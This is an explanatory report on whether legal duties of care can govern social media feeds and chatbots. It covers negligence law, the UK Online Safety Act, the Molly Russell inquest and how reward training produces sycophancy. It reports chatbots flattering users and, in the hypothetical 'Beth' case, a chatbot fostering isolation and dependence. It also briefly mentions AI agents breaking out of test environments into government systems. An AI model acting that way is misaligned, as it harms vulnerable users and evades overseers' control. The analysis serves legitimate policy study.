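# Duties of care for chatbots that influence what users believe and feel

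## What a duty of care is, and how feeds and chatbots work

In law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to other people. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and employers owe one to staff. Judges developed the idea over many cases, and parliaments later wrote versions of it into statutes on workplaces and land. *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) proposed that the UK Parliament extend the duty to social media companies, requiring them to protect people from reasonably foreseeable harm arising from their services. Carnegie UK, the charity that backed the proposal, summarised it in *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* (2024). Its example of a source of harm was the recommender system, the software that selects and ranks posts for each user.

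Chatbots, which generate their own replies in conversation, reached the public in large numbers only after that proposal. Families now allege that some of them contributed to deaths. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) lists one such lawsuit, a wrongful-death claim that the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. Lawmakers have begun to apply the older duty to chatbots or to write new rules alongside it. Whether a duty designed for feeds can also govern chatbots depends on what the duty demands and what each kind of company controls.

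### The four elements of negligence

The court-made duty of care belongs to negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with careless injury. An injured person who sues must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the claimant need only show that each is more probable than not.

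Duty comes first, and what it requires depends on the relationship between the parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that motorists owe other road users reasonable care, while doctors must meet the standard that prevails in their profession. Courts can recognise duties in new situations. As Lord Macmillan said in the British case *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, "The categories of negligence are never closed" (quoted in the UBC Wiki). But courts are slow to hold one party liable for what another did, and Woods and Perrin say successful claims of this kind are rare. This is a serious obstacle to claims against social media companies, because other users write most of the posts.

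A defendant breaches a duty of care by taking less care than a reasonable person would. Good intentions are no defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the danger but made it worse, and the fire burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable.

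Causation has two parts. The breach must have led to an injury that would not otherwise have happened, and the link between them must be close enough that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury. Suppose a driver who is reading a text message knocks down a cyclist, and lightning then strikes the cyclist in the hospital car park. The cyclist would not have been there without the collision, but the driver is not liable for the lightning injury because no driver could reasonably have anticipated it.

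Finally, the damage must be of a kind that courts recognise, such as physical injury or broken property. Purely financial loss often does not qualify, and Woods and Perrin note that English courts have been reluctant to accept mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Negligence law may therefore offer no remedy to someone whom a website has made lonelier or convinced of something false.

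American claimants can also sue under products liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. They do not have to prove that the seller was careless. But the thing sold must be a product, and it is not obvious that a service made of words qualifies.

### How much care is reasonable

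The best-known answer comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke from her moorings in New York harbour after a tug's crew had readjusted her lines. She drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her, and sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Had he been aboard he could have called for help, and nearby tugs had pumps that would have kept her afloat. The court had to decide whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce what it recovered from the others. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is a breach when

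B < P × L.

In a hypothetical example of the test, a feature of an online service has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an injury valued at $5 million, so P × L is $50,000. A company that omits a safeguard that would remove the risk is negligent if the safeguard costs $30,000 a year, but not if it costs $80,000, in which case the injured person bears the loss. If the $30,000 safeguard only halves the risk, it prevents $25,000 of expected harm a year, so omitting it is not negligent either.

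The size of the risk depends on whether one counts it per conversation or across the whole service. A one-in-ten-million chance of injury per conversation sounds negligible, but a service with 100 million conversations a week should then expect ten injuries a week. The company may also pay for a safeguard once and use it in every conversation.

Hand offered the algebra to bring the idea "into relief", and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether custom might excuse an absence at night. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists later named after him. Scholars disagree more deeply about what the formula is for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Richard Posner treats negligence law as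 a way to get society to spend the right amount on safety. Ernest Weinrib objects that this leaves out the wrong that one particular person did to another, which the court is there to put right.

British safety statutes require more than Hand's test does. They often require whatever is "reasonably practicable", and a company may skip a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The $80,000 safeguard against a $50,000 risk, which Hand's test would not require, might well be compulsory under these statutes.

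### Duties that a regulator enforces

A statutory duty is one set out in legislation. Woods and Perrin modelled their proposed duty for social media on Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their staff so far as is reasonably practicable. Under their proposal, a regulator would agree tests for a harm with the company and run them. The company would then spend money on reducing the harm, and the regulator would test again. A company that failed to improve or refused to cooperate would face fines set as a share of its turnover.

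This means the regulator asks whether the company took enough care across its whole service, and nobody has to prove what caused a particular person's injury. The regulator can act before anyone is hurt. The statute can also establish in advance that a duty exists and specify which harms it covers, including emotional harms that a court might not recognise. The disadvantage is that injured people get no compensation from the scheme and depend on how actively the regulator enforces the duty. Woods and Perrin would have given individuals no right to sue for breach of the duty or to complain to the regulator, though approved organisations could have complained on behalf of many people.

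Some other statutory duties have no regulatory scheme attached, such as the duty in the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires those who control land or buildings to keep visitors reasonably safe. It is therefore worth asking who can enforce any new law, as well as who wrote it.

Laws can also require different things of a company. Suppose a feed sends posts about self-harm to a 14-year-old. A duty about outcomes requires the company to have done what it reasonably could to keep children from coming to harm. A duty about process requires it to have assessed the risk, recorded its findings and adopted suitable measures. A ban on named content is broken if these particular posts fell into a forbidden category and stayed up.

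Woods and Perrin preferred duties defined by outcomes. They argued that too many different things happen on a large service for anyone to write a rule for each, and they doubted that judging items one by one, as in broadcasting regulation, would scale. But companies want to know in advance what will satisfy the law. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) say that this kind of pressure turned Britain's broad duty into fairly specific rules, with protection from liability for companies that follow them. They add that process duties can become box-ticking. Statutes usually mix these demands, and the proportions matter more than the title of the act.

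### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system produces a social media feed in stages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The system first gathers candidate posts, perhaps hundreds or hundreds of thousands, from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere. It then scores each one. Last, it assembles the feed roughly in order of score, mixing in advertisements and spacing out posts by the same author.

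The score is mainly a prediction of engagement, meaning what the user will do in the next moments: click, like, reply, share or keep watching. X, formerly Twitter, published its current code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports, and the documentation in xAI's *X algorithm* describes a weighted combination of predicted engagement. In simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

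In another invented example, a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20. A soothing post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. An irritating post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so it ranks higher. It does so because of weights that somebody at the company chose, even though nobody there chose the post itself.

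Companies rank posts by engagement because they can measure it for every post, while they cannot measure whether a post did the user any good. Engagement is sometimes a poor substitute for that benefit. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012 and switched to expected viewing time after misleading thumbnails became widespread, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking system picked for them.

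A duty of care can address how a feed works because the company can change it. The company can remove a post, rank it lower, change a weight or stop recommending strangers' posts to children. The effects of these changes are harder to predict. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that raising a post's score does not increase its audience by a known amount, because the effect depends on users' reactions, and only the company can run the experiment that would measure it. This is a good reason to give a regulator power to demand data.

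### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot generates new text, whereas a feed ranks existing posts. It uses a large language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers.

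Developers first adjust such a model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting program can continue any text, including insults and nonsense. Developers then train it on sample conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

Next come ratings. People compare two replies to the same message and mark the better one. From many such comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. A common method sets the scores so that

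probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores. Many companies now add ratings by other AI models, which compare replies against written principles, and some also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Like engagement, ratings stand in for something harder to measure. If raters tend to like replies that agree with them, training makes the chatbot more agreeable, which can lead to sycophancy, a tendency to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests.

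A chatbot's replies also depend on two things outside its training, the system prompt and memory. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the conversation, normally hidden from the user. It can give the chatbot a name and a manner, put subjects off limits, or prescribe a response when someone mentions suicide, and the provider can change it without retraining the model. Memory carries information between sessions, which the model cannot do by itself because its internal numbers do not ordinarily change during a conversation. The provider's software stores notes or past messages and adds them to the text the model processes in later sessions, so a remark about a divorce in March can affect a reply in June.

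*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company has less control over its chatbot's output than a novelist has over a novel. The user's own messages shape the output so much that one chatbot can take on quite different personalities with different people. But the company chooses the starting personality, sets limits, can monitor use and can update the product after release. The paper concludes that companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harms even though they cannot control every output. This is an ethical argument, and a court would still require the four elements.

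### Assistants and companions

General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle many tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. Providers sell companion chatbots, such as Replika and Nomi, for continuing social or romantic relationships. According to Fraser and colleagues, companions typically express affection, remember personal details and have a consistent personality. They sometimes also have an avatar, engage in sexual role-play or message the user first.

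People do not keep to these categories. Voinea and colleagues describe Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as her boyfriend, named it Leo and specified its character. She said she did not believe Leo was real, but that its effects on her life were. Fraser and colleagues report that people increasingly use general-purpose assistants for company, and that many of the most serious incidents involved those assistants rather than the specialist apps. The distinction still matters in law. California and New York wrote their 2025 laws for companion chatbots, and *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* notes that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the definitions in Britain's Online Safety Act.

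In a negligence claim, duty may be easier to prove for a chatbot than for a feed, because a feed carries other people's posts, while a chatbot's provider has no outside author to blame. Breach is harder to prove. If the problem was that a conversation drifted over several months, there may be no single message that a careful company would have blocked, so a judge or regulator must look instead at the training, the system prompt and the memory. Causation depends on how a long private exchange affected one person, who wrote half of it and may have been unwell before it began. Some writers would add a stronger obligation, and *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes a fiduciary duty, the kind of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client.

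## The United Kingdom: a duty built for feeds, and the chatbots it leaves out

Britain wrote its statutory duty with social media feeds in mind, and the death of Molly Russell became the best-known example of what such a duty should prevent. She died in November 2017, aged 14, after months of looking at posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. The Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament when her inquest opened in September 2022.

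### What Molly Russell's feeds showed her

In the last six months of her life, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts. Of these, 2,100 concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day record from the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity her family founded. That is eleven or twelve a day. The NZ Herald reported that she also engaged with 138 videos on the same themes, and Campaign Asia reported more than 15,000 engagements on Pinterest, across all subjects.

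These totals count what Molly responded to, and she may have searched for some of it. There is less evidence about what the software picked for her. Police who examined her phone told the court that Instagram had recommended 476 accounts to her, and that 34 of them had sad or depressive content. That is only 7%, but a single account can supply many posts. Instagram had also begun ranking the posts in its feed in 2016. Pinterest had sent her an email offering "10 depression pins you might like".

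Judson Hoffman of Pinterest admitted in court that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Elizabeth Lagone of Meta, which owns Instagram, said that most of what Molly had seen was safe, but conceded that two of the posts shown in court broke Instagram's rules. By Meta's account, then, deleting every post that broke the rules would have left most of the material in place.

The coroner, Andrew Walker, considered the stream of material as a whole. *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, reports his conclusion that algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, clips and text, some of which the platforms had selected without Molly asking. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped. Molly already had a depressive illness, and he found it likely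 that this material "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

That wording reflects a lower standard than causation in negligence, because a coroner asks only whether something probably made more than a trivial contribution to the death. The coroner's conclusion was a finding of fact, because an inquest cannot decide civil liability. The family still called it the first time anyone had formally held technology platforms responsible for a child's death.

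Even that finding depended on records the companies held. Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts only in August 2022, less than a month before the hearings began. That October, Walker sent *Molly Russell* (2022), a report on preventing future deaths, to the government, Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. He asked ministers to consider, among other things, an independent regulator, age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and a review of how algorithms supply content, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). The recipients had 56 days to reply and could decline to act if they explained why.

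### How one general duty became many

Woods and Perrin began publishing their proposal in early 2018. They compared a social network to a public space that a company owns. The owner of a pub or an office has to keep people there reasonably safe. The owner of a social network writes the terms of service, builds the software and decides how much to spend on enforcement, so it too can reduce the danger.

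Woods and Perrin modelled their draft duty on the Health and Safety at Work Act. The Act leaves employers to assess their own risks and choose their own precautions, and detailed regulations apply only where the dangers are very great. Inspectors can order an improvement or prohibit an activity, and they prosecute as a last resort. The draft borrowed the Act's language and would have required every operator to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its users were "free from harm arising from its operation or use". A second, weaker duty would have protected people who do not use the service, such as a woman whose intimate pictures someone posts on a site she has never joined.

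Woods and Perrin argued that, under the precautionary principle, a regulator could act on good early evidence without waiting for proof that social media caused the harms in question. They added that long controlled trials are poorly suited to software that companies update almost continuously.

The original proposal covered services that display users' posts to the public or to a large group, and excluded private one-to-one communication. An app in which one person talks to one chatbot displays nothing to anyone else, so it would probably have fallen outside the proposal too.

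The government took up the idea in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019, which promised "an over-arching duty of care" (Nash and Felton, 2023). The Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* showed how Parliament could enact such a duty in a short statute, leaving much of the detail to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government's own draft, published in May 2021, contained no general duty. According to the book chapter *Digital Safety Debates and Regulatory Environments*, the Bill at first had three duties instead: to protect everyone from illegal content, to protect children, and, on services of sufficient reach, to protect adults from content that is harmful but lawful. The duty towards adults was especially controversial, and ministers dropped it. Carnegie UK complained that its replacements dealt narrowly with banning, taking down and restricting posts.

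The *Online Safety Act* became law in October 2023. Part 3 is headed "duties of care". A service on which users share content has separate duties to assess the risk of illegal content (section 9), deal with that content (section 10), let people report it (section 20), run a complaints procedure (section 21), consider free expression and privacy (section 22) and keep records (section 23). Services that children are likely to use have further duties, and some services must also protect journalism and content of democratic importance.

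Nash and Felton likened the Bill to "an old synthetic Christmas tree" with half its branches missing. In *Treating the symptoms or the disease?* (2024), they accept that the finished Act regulates design to some extent, but argue that "a legacy focus on content controls" holds it back. The Policymaker's *The dangers of pluralisation*, written for Australian readers while their government was considering a similar duty, explains how this happens. A duty tied to a type of content makes a company assess its system after posts have filled it, whereas a general duty would make the company examine the system first. For example, a ranking system might show a child bleak posts all evening, few of which promote self-harm. Under a general duty, the company would have to consider how all those posts together affect the child, but under duties about content it could start by counting the posts that belong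 to a listed category, and might find very few.

Harbinja and Leiser, however, make a serious case that a duty of care is the wrong tool for policing expression, particularly where companies must decide what to do about lawful content. A platform that is too cautious about posts silences people who have broken no law, whereas an employer who is too cautious about a machine only loses some output. The threat of a large fine encourages caution. The White Paper had covered everything from national security to harm to individuals, so a company could hardly have known what it had to prevent. A list from Parliament at least lets users and companies see where the limits are.

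The campaigners for a general duty accepted part of this argument. Carnegie UK's *The Online Safety Bill* proposed a "foundation duty" about harmful systems, together with a schedule of priority harms to make the law's scope more certain and get it working sooner, but Parliament did not adopt it.

On 3 November 2026 several people who had shaped the Act discussed its results with the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. In the committee's transcript, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Sir Jeremy Wright, the culture secretary who oversaw the White Paper, still prefers broad principles because he thinks any list of dos and don'ts goes out of date almost immediately. He blames much of the problem on Ofcom, and said that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". Woods told peers that Ofcom's codes focus on removing content and checking ages, both of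 which the Act specifically mentions. Both witnesses were defending a design they had helped create, as Wright acknowledged. But if Woods is right, listing duties has limited what Ofcom tries to do, as well as what companies are required to do.

### What the Act requires of a feed

The duties on illegal content have applied since March 2025. Taylor Wessing's *UK Online Safety Act* says a provider must assess the risk of such content, take proportionate measures in the design or operation of its service to reduce that risk, and take illegal material down swiftly once it knows about it. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) adds that companies must take proactive measures against "priority offences", including terrorism and child sexual abuse. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft Bill, told peers that the Act expects companies to look for such material,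 but that Ofcom denies they have to.

The children's duties took effect in July 2025 and apply to services that children are likely to use. Providers must keep children away from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and must deal with bullying and depictions of serious violence. Adults have no equivalent protection from lawful content, although the largest services must offer them some tools to filter it.

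Ofcom turns these duties into codes of practice, and a company that follows the codes has met its duties, so in practice the codes determine how much a feed has to change. Under Ofcom's children's code, services whose recommender systems pose a medium or high risk must keep content likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and must make violent and bullying content less prominent. Some services must also let children signal that they do not want more of what the system has recommended. These measures remove some posts from the candidates that the feed's scoring formula ranks and push others down. The code does not specify how much weight the formula should give a like or a reply, so engagement can still determine the order of everything else.

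The code on illegal content requires less. A company that tests a change to its recommender system must also measure whether the change would show people more illegal material. When Ofcom published the draft, the Molly Rose Foundation objected that this was the only measure on recommender algorithms, which the charity regards as the main driver of illegal suicide and self-harm content. It complained that, under the children's code, Ofcom expected companies to spend just £80,000 on fixing the algorithms. Ofcom has since set out further measures in *Online Safety* (2025) to strengthen its codes.

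The evidence so far does not show that the children's duties have made feeds safer. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) reports that Instagram and TikTok were still recommending suicide, self-harm and intense depression content to teenage accounts "at an industrial scale", but the charity ran that test a few weeks before the duties began, so it provides only a baseline. Better evidence comes from Ofcom's research, which found that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the duties began, according to a summary by the chair of the Lords committee in November 2026. Wright suggested that the harms may be multiplying while regulation keeps pace. That is possible, but unchanged exposure could also mean that regulation has no effect. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) calls the Act "a crucial part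 of the solution" that is "not working as intended", and recommends that Parliament strengthen it.

### One reply from four chatbots

The Act regulates three kinds of service: user-to-user services, which let people share content with one another; search services, which let people search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot comes under the Act if it meets one of these definitions or forms part of a service that does. Coverage does not depend on how dangerous the chatbot is.

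The Act does not apply to a chatbot that only talks to its user, does not search and cannot generate pornography. Many companion apps fit this description, including some designed for long, intimate conversations. If one of them encouraged a 15-year-old who said she wanted to hurt herself, the Act would not have required the provider to assess the risk of such a reply, and Ofcom could not fine the provider for failing to do so. If the same app could generate sexual images, the provider would have to check users' ages before showing them. Sexual role-play in text alone would not trigger that requirement, which covers only images, video and audio.

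A chatbot with a web search function can count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, with duties about illegal content and children's safety. This brings in many general-purpose assistants, although *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* states more broadly that they have fallen outside the Act's definitions. The coverage may still be partial, because the search duties concern what people encounter in or through search results, and a language model can answer a user without searching. A provider might also escape the duties by removing web search, which creates an incentive to drop a feature that can make answers more accurate.

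A third provider lets users invent characters and share them. A service where users share content with one another is a user-to-user service, and Ofcom said in a 2024 open letter to the industry that this includes services where users create chatbots for others to talk to. It treats what those chatbots generate as user-generated content. The encouraging reply therefore falls within the Act if it comes from a character that another user made, but not if it comes from an identical character that the company's own staff wrote for a closed app. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from negligence law, where courts are slower to blame a company for what an outsider did than for what it did itself.

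The last chatbot is part of a social network, as Grok is on X. The Act already covers the network as a user-to-user service, and a picture that a user generates and then posts counts as user content. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had created. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a press release from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The Act applies less strongly to a reply that the girl receives privately and never shares, because its user-to-user duties cover content that other users may encounter.

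Even a provider covered by the Act, which must deal with illegal content and specified kinds of content harmful to children, has no express duty about a chatbot that flatters a lonely adult for six months or makes it painful for him to leave. Fraser and colleagues say that newer chatbot laws elsewhere also tend to focus on discrete harms. The Russell inquest had already shown this weakness in the regulation of feeds, since most of the posts in that case were individually within the rules.

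### What ministers, Parliament and Ofcom did in 2026

Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, found that chatbot use was more common among children than among adults, two thirds of whom used them. Both groups used them for companionship. Ofcom had already said that it could act only on the harms the Act covers, and that any change to its powers was up to government and Parliament.

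The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers a power to close this gap. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it, which runs until 26 January 2027. Ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later in 2027. Until those regulations take effect, a chatbot that only talks to its user remains outside the Online Safety Act.

The proposals cover chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal material, and then reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine a provider that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. DCMS recognises that chatbots are hard to supervise because they talk to one person in private, "often for hours at a time".

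But the consultation concerns only illegal content. Rules on that would cover child sexual abuse material, and the reply in the example if it amounts to illegal encouragement of self-harm. They would not cover lawful material that the Act keeps from children on social media, such as some posts about eating disorders, unless ministers go further. They also would not cover emotional dependence or persuasion. Illegality is also harder to establish for a chatbot's output than for a post. The offence of encouraging suicide depends on a person's intention, and a language model's output has no human author in the ordinary sense, so the regulations will have to specify whose intention counts.

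In November MPs pressed for earlier checks. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in how Britain regulates AI, including evidence of safety before release, independent verification of companies' safety claims, a power to stop dangerous systems, and liability and redress. Pre-release testing would suit chatbots in one respect, because a provider can simulate thousands of conversations before the public uses the product. However, the committee focused mainly on the most capable AI models, and was alarmed by incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. A model could pass every test for such behaviour and still encourage a teenager to depend on it. Lawmakers who want evidence about emotional harm would have to ask for it specifically and decide how many turns of conversation a test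 should last.

Product safety law already requires toy makers to show that a toy is safe before they sell it. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers broad powers to make safety rules for products, but it defines a product as a "tangible item". Rules for a talking doll could therefore take account of the software inside it, but the Act does not cover the same chatbot on a website. The girl in the example would have the protection of product rules if she confided in a toy, but not if she opened the same company's app on her phone. The phone is tangible, but its manufacturer did not make the chatbot. Claimants in the United States are asking courts to treat chatbots as products so that they can sue for compensation. Even if a British court accepted that argument in a claim for damages, safety rules made under the 2025 Act would still cover only tangible items.

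## How influence in a conversation differs from influence through a feed

A 15-year-old in Britain has more legal protection from a bleak video in her feed than from a bleak reply in a chatbot-only app. Whether that makes sense depends on how feeds and chatbots influence her. Suppose Beth, who is 15, is low after a break-up and spends her evenings for the next fortnight either on a video feed or talking to a general-purpose assistant.

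### Two weeks with a feed

Most feeds use the same kind of weighted sum as X, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). X's current code predicts 15 kinds of action, PPC Land reports, including how long the user will linger on a post and whether she will block its author. Beth's feed uses only three:

score = (1 × probability of a click) + (0.02 × expected seconds watched) + (10 × probability of a share)

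| Day | Video | Click | Seconds watched | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comedy sketch | 30% | 10 | 2% | 0.70 |
| 1 | Break-up story | 20% | 12 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 4 | Comedy sketch | 20% | 6 | 2% | 0.52 |
| 4 | Break-up story | 35% | 25 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 10 | Break-up story | 35% | 25 | 1% | 0.95 |
| 10 | Video about hopelessness | 30% | 35 | 0% | 1.00 |

On the first day the comedy sketch ranks higher, and the feed looks much as it did before the break-up. But Beth scrolls past the sketches and watches several break-up stories to the end, so by day 4 the predictions have changed and the order has reversed. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that such software predicts what a user will do largely from what similar users did with similar posts. Other people who lingered over break-up stories also watched videos about life not being worth the effort. By day 10 one of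 those videos is at the top of Beth's feed, although she never searched for it and would never share it. The company has not changed the weights since day 1, and nobody there knows that she had a boyfriend.

Real predictions are much less certain than these. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. Recommender systems predict accurately across millions of people but poorly for any one of them, so Beth would also see many posts unrelated to her mood.

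The hopelessness video wins on watch time alone. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call this "engagement fungibility", meaning that when reactions are added together, a lot of one makes up for the absence of another. They rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how it would spread posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts from unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the software predicted enough replies and quotations, which take more thought than a like, did reduce that exposure. The simulation was about misinformation, and the number of replies would be a poor guide to whether a video is good for Beth. Still, a regulator who ordered a company to adjust its weights might achieve very little, and would do better to examine what can reach the top under the formula.

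### Two weeks with a chatbot

In the other fortnight, Beth opens the chatbot for help with a history essay. Fraser and colleagues note that people often start with practical tasks and become attached only later. On the second evening she mentions the break-up and asks, "He never really cared about me, did he?" The model could agree that he probably never did and tell her she deserves better, or it could say that nobody could know that from one message and ask what happened.

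Suppose that 70 out of 100 people who compare these replies prefer the one that agrees. Under the formula that turns ratings into reward scores, that preference gives the agreeing reply a lead of about 0.85 points. A common training method then, in theory, changes the chatbot's behaviour like this:

new odds of the agreeing reply = old odds × e^(0.85 / β)

β is a setting that limits how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely before training, the agreeing one appears about 85% of the time when β is 0.5 and 97% of the time when β is 0.25. At the lower setting, Beth will see the other reply only 3% of the time, although three in ten raters preferred it.

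Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) write in *Affective AI Safety* that raters reward warmth, validation and agreement. Raters also judge replies one at a time, so their scores don't measure how a fortnight of such replies affects someone. After an update in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised users so lavishly that they found it disturbing, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy*. Developers can counteract this pressure towards flattery, for example by adding ratings that penalise it.

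Each reply also changes the next message. The evening after the chatbot tells Beth that her boyfriend never cared, she asks why people pretend to love each other, which takes the first answer for granted. The model generates its reply from the whole conversation, including its own earlier text, so the assumption remains unless something removes it. On day 5 she mentions that her friend Jess still talks to him, and the chatbot sympathises with her for feeling betrayed. The provider's software saves a note about this. On day 9 she asks whether she has to go to Jess's birthday party. The software adds the note to the model's input, and the chatbot tells her that it is fine to protect her peace. By day 14 she has missed the party and is talking to the chatbot until one in the morning.

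None of those replies broke an obvious rule, and each would look kind on its own. The same process could also have helped her. If the chatbot had asked on day 2 what had happened, she might have remembered that he had been decent to her for a year, and she might have rung Jess.

Ifländer and colleagues describe a feedback loop between a user's mood and a chatbot's replies. In older conversational systems, one process classified the user's emotion and another produced a response. A large language model does both at once. The distress in Beth's words affects the wording of the reply, and the reply affects her mood when she writes her next message. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux*, name a loop of this kind after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share.

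Such a loop is hard to notice from a single exchange. If Beth's low mood starts at 3 on a scale where 10 is despair, and each exchange makes it 10% worse, it reaches 3.3 after one exchange and 7.8 after ten. If each exchange instead lowers the score by 10%, it falls to 1.0 after ten. A reviewer who read only one exchange would usually see a change of a few tenths of a point, and could easily miss which way it was going.

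Ifländer and colleagues think three things strengthen the loop: sycophancy, features that make the chatbot seem like a person, and design that exploits weakness, such as removing natural stopping points. They conclude that chatbots are "categorically different" from systems that only detect emotions or only provoke them. That claim is too strong if applied to feeds. Their paper classifies harms and does not measure the loop, and Beth's feed also had a loop, because being low made her watch sad videos for longer. But the feed responded to how long she watched, while the chatbot responded to her reasons for being sad.

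### Who wrote the words

Strangers filmed every video in Beth's feed, but the chatbot's provider has no outside author to blame for the reply about her boyfriend. This strengthens the case for a duty of care. However, no employee chose the words of that reply, so a court needs a way to connect them to the company.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers one based on how companies build these systems. Every machine-learning system starts with a goal that a person chose, and Hilbert traces human decisions through five layers: the goal, the training, the deployment, the user's messages and the oversight after release. In Beth's case, people made raters' approval a goal, chose the training data, organised the ratings, wrote the system prompt and decided what settings a 15-year-old would get. Beth typed her messages, and somebody should have been checking after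 release whether conversations like hers go wrong. Hilbert treats this checking as a continuing duty of care.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Suppose an ordinary die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row, which happens about once in 1,300 sets of five rolls. Its maker chose to sell a die that would do this at a predictable rate, even without choosing any particular roll. For Hilbert, a party's responsibility depends on how specifically it intended the output and how well it could have foreseen that type of harm. A clear warning might transfer some responsibility to an adult user, but it would transfer much less to Beth, who was looking for help with an essay.

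Hilbert's argument is useful, though its claim that human intention runs unbroken through every layer is close to true by definition, and it is equally true of harmless chatbots. The argument depends mostly on foreseeability, meaning that the provider is responsible if it knew, or should have known, that training on approval tends to produce conversations like this one. Hilbert applies the same reasoning to feeds that maximise engagement, where he divides responsibility between the platform and its users. His theory therefore makes it easier to hold the providers of both products responsible, but the lack of an outside author still counts only against the chatbot's provider. The American lawsuits have also raised the separate question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

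### Selecting posts and generating replies

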